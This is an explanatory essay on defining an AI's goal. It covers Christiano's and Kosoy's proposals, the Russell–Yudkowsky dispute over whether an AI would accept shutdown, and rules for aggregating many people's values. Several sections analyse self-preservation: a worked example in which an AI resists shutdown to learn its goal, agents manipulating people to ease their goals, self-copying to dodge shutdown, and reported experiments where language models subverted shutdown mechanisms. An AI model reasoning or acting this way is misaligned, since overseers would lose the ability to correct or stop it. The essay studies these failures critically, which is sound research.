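Nobody can compute the result of a simulated thousand-year deliberation. In a discussion with Christiano, Kosoy argued that a goal defined by such a simulation has no structure for an AI to exploit, and that building an AI to pursue it is probably infeasible for reasons of computational complexity. Christiano replied that people already pursue abstract goals that they cannot evaluate. Someone could try to bring about whatever an elaborate process of reflection would favor, making their best guess at what that is, while surviving and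 gathering resources as well as anyone else. Kosoy answered that people are good at this only for special kinds of goals. For example, their intuition about mathematical claims comes from experience with claims that have fairly short proofs, and it may be useless for others.

Christiano conceded that an optimal estimator almost certainly does not exist for such a goal, but thought an AI could do without one. In his view, it needs to excel only at short-term tasks, such as gathering resources, where it gets plenty of feedback. That may be enough for a useful AI, but the AI would be very good at gaining power while having only vague ideas about what the power is for. The plan is safe only if those ideas are right about the things that matter most.

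Kosoy suggested that her own plan, which infers a utility function from a person, could train an AI on many simulated agents whose goals the programmers already know and then apply it to humans. Christiano doubted that anyone could simulate realistic enough agents. For example, an AI that cannot solve Sudoku puzzles can still check people's solutions, so it would notice that simulated people who fail at Sudoku are not real. He also pointed out that an estimator's long-run guarantee means little unless the training examples are as complex as the case that matters. That objection applies equally to his own proposal.

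### A verdict that nobody will check

An AI that is 70% sure of U₁ may never find out whether it was right, whereas a weather forecaster can compare many 70% forecasts with the weather. Another well-designed AI could be 85% sure on the same evidence and would then take A instead of C, so the choice depends on a probability that nobody can test.

Researchers could check the AI's predictions indirectly by asking the real Maya to think about a question for an hour, a day and a month, and comparing her answers with what the AI predicted. If the predictions were good, and no worse for the longer periods, people could have some confidence in them. But a month is much shorter than a thousand years, and the real Maya doesn't have an unlimited computer or copies of herself to argue with.

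The AI can also learn about the simulated Maya by watching real people. Christiano hoped that an AI as smart as its designers could reason about the outcome as well as they can, perhaps by realizing that it can ask them. This depends on the AI understanding why its goal has the form it does, and so connecting a long formula with the people around it. Christiano was not sure it would. He also worried that an AI starting from the universal prior might conclude that it lives in somebody's simulation, and then draw quite different conclusions from what it sees.

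Kosoy raised a more basic question about what counts as an approximate prediction of a long deliberation. If the predicted verdict matches the real one except that it omits the word "not", it is 99% accurate by one measure and worse than useless by another. She thought choosing the right measure might require another solution to the problem of specifying the goal. Christiano answered that the AI never needs to settle on one predicted verdict. It compares acts by their expected scores, as in the example of A, B and C, so an error matters only as far as it changes those scores.

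This answers the question of measurement well, because the verdict itself determines which errors matter. It doesn't supply the probabilities, though. The existing tools give an AI a principled way to form beliefs about Maya's verdict and keep them consistent, but no assurance that the beliefs will be accurate when the AI has to act. Such beliefs are more useful for ruling out disasters than for choosing the best possible future, because the AI can rule out a disaster without knowing the details of what Maya would want.

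### Can the AI talk itself into an easy goal?

Suppose U₁ is easier to satisfy than U₂, so that the best available act scores 10 under U₁ but only 2 under U₂. The AI will expect a higher score if it comes to believe in U₁, so it might look only for arguments that favor U₁.

If the AI's goal has a fixed definition, reading one-sided arguments would be a mistake by its own standards, because doing so would not change the output of the computation, and A would still score 0 if U₂ were correct. A consistent reasoner also cannot expect to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. The quick estimate described earlier has a 66% chance of raising the AI's confidence in U₁ to about 95% and a 34% chance of lowering it to about 21%, so its average confidence afterward is still 70%.

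The danger is greater when the AI's actions can change which values count as correct. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that an agent that updates its values is choosing its future values. If it adopts whatever people say, it can ask leading questions or avoid people whose answers would be inconvenient. This can happen in Dewey's formula if the designers choose P(U | w) badly, because the AI's actions affect w.

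Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers the related problem of an AI that changes people so that they are easier to please. He proposes that the AI judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. Choosing a time before the AI starts would give the same protection as QACI's early session. However, people may learn something about morality after that time, and the AI would ignore it unless the earlier people would have wanted it to count.

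Even with a fixed definition of its goal, an AI can reason badly about what that goal is. An AI with limited time must choose which arguments to examine and when to stop, and it might also modify the methods it uses to choose. If it kept whichever methods led it to expect high scores, it would drift toward believing that the definition specifies easy goals. Designers would have to select the methods for accuracy, which they can measure only on questions whose answers somebody can check.

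### Leaving decision theory for later

To use an ordinary utility function U(w), an AI needs a probability distribution over possible worlds and an account of what would happen if it took each act. The second is hard to provide because an AI is a program. If the program outputs A, then it is logically impossible for it to output B, and researchers have no agreed theory of how to reason about what would happen if it did.

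In "indirect decision theory", Christiano avoids committing to answers. He replaces U(w) with

U′(a) = how good I would judge the act a to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

The person reflecting can work out which probabilities to use and what "if" means, and apply the conclusions to the act a. Until then, the AI treats these questions as part of its uncertainty about U′. Christiano also argues that acts may be easier to judge than worlds. Someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate something as vast as a world, whereas an act is closer to what people already understand.

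Judging an act usually requires knowing its consequences, which the reflecting person may not foresee. Christiano replies that this person needs to be only as wise as the AI, because a good effect that the AI cannot anticipate either could not have guided its choice. This seems right for good effects. The AI may also be able to cause harm that neither of them foresees, but a better definition of its goal would not prevent that.

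The AI also has to form beliefs about U′ before it has any idea what the reflection would conclude. It does this using a method for logical uncertainty that its designers chose, and if that method is bad, the AI may never discover that a better one exists. Christiano acknowledges that an AI still has to solve the practical problem of predicting the effects of its actions. His proposal keeps philosophical mistakes out of the definition of the goal, but the AI pursuing that goal can still make them.

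Knowing U′ completely might not be enough either. In the discussion with Kosoy, Christiano imagined someone who strongly objects to any text that contains a hidden message. An AI could know this rule exactly and still be uncertain whether its own act breaks it, because it could be unable to tell a text with a well-hidden message from an ordinary one.

### Why the AI might not accept correction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, bases his approach to safety on the hope that an AI unsure of its goal would let people switch it off when they object. In his "assistance games", an AI tries to maximize a person's utility function, which only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues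 in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an act and let a person switch it off. An uncertain robot gains by letting the person decide, because the person stops the bad acts and allows the good ones.

Yudkowsky replied in *Problem of fully updated deference* that the robot has a better option. Suppose an AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, and that they want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. The scores below are invented.

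| What the AI does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips, yellow staples or half of each | 5 |
| Lets people switch it off, expecting that what they do next will score 6 under either theory | 6 |
| Resists at a cost of 1, learns which theory is right, and acts on it | 9 |

The AI would let people switch it off if it didn't have the last option. That option gives it reason to learn what it can from them and then ignore them. It has this reason from the start if it can foresee that it will eventually learn enough.

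Having more theories does not help. With a million possibilities, the AI's own guess would be almost worthless, so it would have a stronger reason to prefer people's judgment, but learning the answer would also be worth more.

Designers might try to make the AI believe that it cannot learn about its goal by watching people, but according to Yudkowsky this removes its reason to defer, since it defers only if it thinks that what people do reflects its true goal. Permanent uncertainty does not make the AI defer either. Once it has learned everything it practically can, it acts on an average of the remaining candidates. In the earlier example, that average is 0.7U₁ + 0.3U₂, a single fixed utility function, so the AI again has reason to stop people from changing that function.

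Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell said that an AI should never be certain of something false, and that the paperclip example works only because the designers gave every sensible goal a probability of zero. He argued that an AI that still had doubts would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If its final goal differed from the true one by only 0.1%, he said, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

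Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the resources needed to gather it, which may happen long before the AI is certain. He also thought that any rule people now know how to write would lead the AI, after that learning, to a goal far from human values. The blog's author concluded that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing would correct.

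For goals defined by a formula, Yudkowsky's side of this argument is stronger. Russell's reply depends on the true goal being among the AI's hypotheses. An AI with Christiano's goal has hypotheses about what the formula outputs, and it can refine them by thinking, without asking anyone. If the formula has picked out a stranger instead of Maya, the designers could truthfully object that they meant Maya, but this would not change the AI's estimate of what the formula outputs.

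Indirect decision theory offers a partial reply, because "resist the people at the switch" is one of the acts that the reflecting person would score. Suppose the probability is q that Maya would score any AI that fought off living people at 0. In the last table, resisting would then have an expected score of 9(1 − q), and the AI would let people switch it off if q were above one third. Many people probably would condemn such an AI, so this could make a difference. But q is a belief about the verdict, and it would change as the AI learned more. People would most need the switch if the formula had found the stranger, who might not mind an AI that resists.

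Yudkowsky wanted an AI that expects its own conclusions about its goal to be wrong, even after it has taken that expectation into account. He compared this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveler in Damascus that he will die in whichever city he chooses, whether he stays or flees to Aleppo. The AI would likewise expect any action it chose to be the wrong one, except shutting down. Yudkowsky suggested this as a direction for research and did not have a design.

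In a more recent mathematical treatment, Benavoli and colleagues model a person who sends the robot messages about their preferences, from which it learns their utility function. If the person is fully rational, the robot always stays under human supervision. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want, and even that does not guarantee it. The robot chooses among the same three moves as in the original game, so the result does not cover an AI that can resist and continue to learn.

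They also show that people can look less rational than they are. Someone forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes people can always compare options will take this for a mistake and have less reason to defer to them. Researchers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a separate rule for shutdown. If an AI's score is the sum of its task score and a bonus for obeying, a sufficiently valuable task will outweigh the bonus, however large it is. They would instead give obedience lexical priority, so that the AI compares acts by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. This AI lets people switch it off even if it is sure that Maya's verdict favors resisting.

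A rule of this kind is needed in practice as well as in theory. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize over a user's requests. The experiments do not test Yudkowsky's argument, because the models had no formally defined goal, but they show that instructing a model to allow shutdown is not enough.

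Lexical priority has its own drawbacks. An AI that always puts obedience first would give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of disobeying from one in a trillion to one in two trillion, unless its designers told it to ignore such tiny differences. The designers would also have to define obedience by hand, which brings back some of the difficulty of listing values. Under a careless definition, an AI would count as shut down if it let people switch off its hardware after copying itself to another computer.

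## How the values of many people become one goal

An AI that located Maya and correctly predicted her verdict would know what one person wants. Most of the proposals aim to serve many people, who may still disagree however long they reflect. A designer therefore has to choose an aggregation rule, a method for turning several people's values into one ranking or goal, or let somebody else choose one.

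### Three policies, three rules

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carla must live under one of three policies, and the AI knows how much each of them values each policy. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Carla | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 180 |
| Z | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 3 | 189 |

The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) define all three rules. The sum picks X, although Carla gets almost nothing. The worst-off rule, which compares only the lowest scores, picks Y. The Nash product picks Z because it favors both a high total and an even split. For example, two people with 4 points each have a product of 16, while two people with 2 and 6 points have a product of 12.

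Two seemingly technical changes alter these results. Suppose someone records Carla's values on a scale five times as large, so that she scores 5, 25 and 15. Or suppose that without an agreement Ann and Bob would each have 5 and Carla would have nothing, and that the Nash product counts only gains above those amounts.

| Case | Sum | Worst-off rule | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | X | Y | Z |
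| Carla's scale multiplied by 5 | Y (37) | Z (6 for Y, 7 for Z) | Z (945) |
| No agreement gives 5, 5 and 0 | X | Y | X (25, against 24 for Z) |

Nothing about Carla changes in the middle row, just as a room doesn't grow when someone measures it in feet.

### No common unit

A utility function represents a person's choices, including choices between gambles. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the choices it represents, so an AI cannot tell from Carla's choices which scale is right. Before the AI adds her score to Ann's, it needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about how much a gain to one person counts compared with a gain to another. To apply the worst-off rule, the AI must compare how well off people are, not just how much they gain.

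The Nash product avoids both comparisons, because putting Carla's scores on a larger scale multiplies all three products by the same factor. But its ranking depends on where each person's zero is. Adding 10 to all of Carla's scores leaves the sum's ranking unchanged but gives X the highest Nash product.

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts with Harsanyi's. Arrow worked with rankings alone and proved that no rule for combining them meets a short list of reasonable conditions. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives an example of how much rankings leave out. Four kindergarten children prefer one option because it gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only the other option would cure. The rankings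 show only that four children prefer the first option and one prefers the second.

Few people would hesitate over that case, so some comparisons between people must make sense. It is harder to find a unit for less extreme comparisons. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) start from goods that everyone values in the same steady way. If an extra dollar raises each person's utility by one point, the dollar is a common unit. They extend this to abstract goods and show that summing ordinary utilities, summing utilities after rescaling each person's to a standard range, and maximizing the Nash product are all sums in different units. The Nash product is included because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. Its unit is a proportional gain, so doubling Carla's gain counts as much as doubling Ann's. They do not claim that any of these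 units measures how people feel, and when several units fit, somebody has to choose one on other grounds.

Rescaling to a standard range is the simplest way to treat people alike. Each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. X then gets 2 points, Z gets 1.5 and Y gets 1, whatever scale Carla uses. But the result depends on the list of options. Suppose we add a policy W that is worth 0 to Ann, 0 to Bob and 1 to Carla. Nobody prefers W to X, yet Y now wins with 2.2 points, against 2.1 for Z and 2 for X. This happens because Ann's and Bob's losses under Y are small compared with their losses under W.

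Peitler and Schlag would rescale people's utilities over the available options in bargaining, and over every possible option in the setting when making policy. They warn that a planner who can choose the set of options case by case could justify almost any choice. Neither method suits a very powerful AI particularly well, because its possible options run from paradise to torture, and the differences people argue about today would be a tiny part of that range.

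### Harsanyi's theorem

Some writers on AI alignment, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, justify adding up preferences with a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, so a utility function can represent them.
2. The AI's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the AI is too.

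It follows that the AI's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's,

U = w₀ + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_Nu_N,

where the w's are constants. To make sure that the weights are positive, the AI must also prefer whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes.

The three policies show why the result has to be a sum. Suppose there is also a policy D, worth 8 to Ann, 8 to Bob and 3 to Carla. A coin toss between X and Y has the same expected value for each of them, so they are all indifferent between D and the toss. The AI must be indifferent too, and by its axioms a coin toss is worth the average of its outcomes. The AI's value for D is therefore halfway between its values for X and Y. The same reasoning applies to every such combination, so the AI's values must be a weighted sum of the three people's values.

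The theorem does not determine the weights. If Ann and Bob each have a weight of 1, X wins when Carla's weight is below 2, Y wins when it is above 2, and all three policies tie when it is 2. Z can win alone only if Ann's weight is greater than Bob's. Harsanyi defended equal weights with his own version of the veil of ignorance. But equal weights have no meaning until the utilities share a scale, and *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem cannot supply one.

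*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the third premise still produce something close to a weighted sum. A larger problem is that the theorem fails if people disagree about probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. For example, two heirs might both prefer a lawsuit to an equal split because each is 90% sure of winning. They agree on suing, but at least one of them is wrong about the odds. CEV would probably remove this kind of agreement by giving both heirs the same facts before considering their wishes. So idealizing people can make it easier to combine their values, even if they still want different things.

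### What bargaining needs instead

The Nash bargaining solution needs a no-agreement point, which is what each person would have if the others did not cooperate. In the example, moving that point from zero for everyone to 5 for Ann, 5 for Bob and 0 for Carla leaves Carla with 1 point instead of 3, because Ann and Bob can now manage without her. A company that keeps full control of its AI when there is no deal has the same advantage over the public.

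People who agree on a starting point may still disagree about which bargain to choose. With a starting point of 5, 5 and 0, the Nash product selects X, while Gauthier's rule selects Z. Gauthier's rule rejects X because Carla would give up 80% of her possible gain, whereas nobody gives up more than 60% under Z.

The Nash rule also conflicts with expected utility. The coin toss between X and Y gives people expected utilities of 8, 8 and 3, with a product of 192, which beats X, Y and Z. But if the coin lands on X, the product is only 100, and an AI that applied the rule again would toss again instead of carrying out X. Peitler and Schlag prove that no expected-utility ranking can always agree with the Nash solution. A defender can answer that a toss is fair because it gives Carla a chance, and that the AI should stick to the outcome. The AI would then have to remember how it reached a decision,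 whereas an ordinary maximizer considers only what it can still achieve.

Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the product over possible outcomes, which gives the toss a value of 140. Their formula then violates Harsanyi's third premise, because it gives D a value of 192 even though everyone is indifferent between D and the toss.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, defend a method that can reject an option every party prefers. It combines moral theories, weighting each by the share of people who support it, and then adjusts the weights to the situation, since a theory that depends on forecasts deserves less trust when forecasts are poor.

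Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many people if the blockade lasts, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has time for only one room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, has 60% support. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows established rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences, has 40%. Under both theories, the left room is the better choice.

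| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

For the left room, both theories rely on the robot's poor forecast of the blockade, so their relative weights stay the same. For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises. The robot therefore chooses the right room, although both theories recommend the left one.

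Szabo and Modgil compare this violation of unanimity to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women once had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is acceptable. The comparison could support the opposite view, since people usually trust the figures for each department more than the misleading total.

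The robot may still be right to save the patient, since both theories depend on the same unreliable forecast. But it could include that doubt in the scores. If it halved both scores for the left room and kept the original weights, the left room would get 1.1 and the right room 1.2. The robot would still save the patient, but without overruling a unanimous preference, because the two-level theory would prefer the right room. Unanimity is a good requirement for values, but people can agree about what to do because they share a mistake about the facts.

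### Where each proposal puts the choice

| Proposal | How it combines people | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Acts on strong agreement | How to compare the strength of different people's wishes |
| Coherent aggregated volition | Looks for a goal and belief set close to everyone's | The measure of distance and the type of average |
| Coherent blended volition | Participants accept a blend | Who participates, and what happens if they accept several blends or none |
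| Christiano's formalization, ARC's delegates, QACI | The deliberator decides | Who the deliberator is |
| Ku's MetaEthical.AI | Finds a center of gravity between people's rational values | The welfare function and any weights between people |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Produces one utility function for each person | How to combine those functions |
| Hypothetical agreement | Looks for terms that people could accept | How to compare objections, or where bargaining starts |

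If failing to agree gives Ann 5, Bob 5 and Carla 0, all three would rather have any of the policies than no agreement. Their wishes cohere on acting but not on which policy to choose. An AI that followed CEV strictly and left the disputed matter open would produce the outcome that all three like least. Yudkowsky avoids some deadlocks by letting a firm preference outweigh a larger number of weak ones, but that requires comparing preferences between people, as the sum does.

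*Coherent Aggregated Volition* leaves the type of average open, and the choice matters here as it did for the friends' birthday plans. Suppose three people are choosing among policies X, Y and Z, and a policy's distance from a person's goals is how far it falls short of that person's favorite. X has distances of 0, 0 and 4, Y has 4, 4 and 0, and Z has 1, 3 and 2. X has the smallest sum of distances, but Z has the smallest sum of squares. Even a single average that treats everyone alike can leave a tie, as happened with the three consistent belief sets in the treatment example. Choosing a distance measure also involves an interpersonal comparison, since simply counting differences treats a mild wish like a desperate one.

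*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* uses a social welfare function twice, once to combine one person's simulated future selves and once to combine different people. Ku gives three weights for the future selves, but for combining people she specifies only a center of gravity. She agreed that people should rank gambles. If she also accepted Harsanyi's premises, they would lead to a weighted sum, and she would need weights for people too.

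Contractualist unanimity is the hardest rule to express in numbers. *Bounded Morality* (2026) models it as the worst-off rule, which picks Y. But Scanlon compares objections, and Carla's objection to X might be that she loses the 4 points she would have had under Y. Measured this way, the strongest objections to X and Y are each 4, and the strongest objection to Z is 3, so people have least reason to reject Z. Multiplying Carla's scale by 5 makes her objections to X and Z so large that Y wins instead. Even if the AI considers objections one at a time, it still has to compare the objections of different people.

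Developers already combine people's preferences without explicitly choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, many people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model on a single score learned from all the comparisons. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticizes this method for largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile people. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. In the example, X would win with 4 points, against 3 for Z and 2 for Y, even if Carla's life depended on Y. The 2026 paper offers methods that maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. For instance, if nobody's score could fall below 2, maximizing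 the sum would select Z.

### Does a deliberator solve the problem?

Christiano's 2012 formalization contains no aggregation rule. The simulated person can study Harsanyi, Nash and Scanlon for a thousand years, consult simulated people who disagree, and choose a rule or invent a better one. This is an advantage because a designer who programs an AI today to sum people's utilities cannot take that rule back if the reasons for it turn out to be bad, and nobody has a convincing general answer to how to measure different people's utilities in the same units.

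More time to reflect can help correct mistakes in reasoning, but people may also choose different rules because they care about different things. Suppose a utilitarian, a follower of Rawls and a bargaining theorist each keep their views after reflection. The utilitarian would choose X, the Rawlsian Y and the bargaining theorist Z. Designers who know this can determine the policy by choosing who deliberates. Even a kind lone deliberator is what Arrow called a "dictator", someone whose ranking always becomes the group's.

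Using several deliberators recreates the problem of combining values, because the group needs its own way to decide. If the three vote on two policies at a time, Z beats each of the others by two votes to one. If a second utilitarian replaces the bargaining theorist, X beats each of the others by the same margin. The deliberators could instead talk until they agree, but then the result depends on who is more stubborn or persuasive. ARC's chain of delegates and QACI have the same problem.

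Deferral is therefore a good way to find the best rule, but a poor way to decide who may impose it on everyone else. It would work well if thoughtful people came to agree on how to treat one another, even if they still wanted different things. It also gives designers a reason to pick deliberators whose views about fairness differ, and to publish the procedure the group will use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a project to optimize everyone's combined preferences would more likely impose its creators' values. Designers who choose the deliberator could also impose their own values through a formula.

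### What happens when someone joins

The choice of whom to include can change the result as much as the choice of rule. Suppose Dan joins the other three, and values X at 0, Y at 5 and Z at 2. Y now has the highest sum, with 22 points against 21 for each of the others. The Nash product gives Dan even more influence, because his zero makes the product for X zero, however much the others gain from it. If somebody joins who gains nothing from any policy, every product is zero and the policies all tie.

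People who do not yet exist pose a problem for each rule. Bargaining requires a no-agreement point, but someone who would never be born without the agreement has none. The sum can include future people, but an AI that can create minds could then raise the total by making many easily satisfied people. If each person has equal weight, anyone who could copy their mind a thousand times would gain a thousand shares of the decision.

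If an AI's goal includes animals' values, its designers cannot decide whose values to include separately from how to compare them. Suppose the AI rescaled every creature's values to run from 0 to 1. The difference between a hen's worst and best lives would then count as much as the difference between a human's worst and best lives, and chickens would dominate the total because there are so many of them. A designer who thinks this is wrong has to decide how much less a hen's range should count, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor any record of the hen's choices will provide that number.
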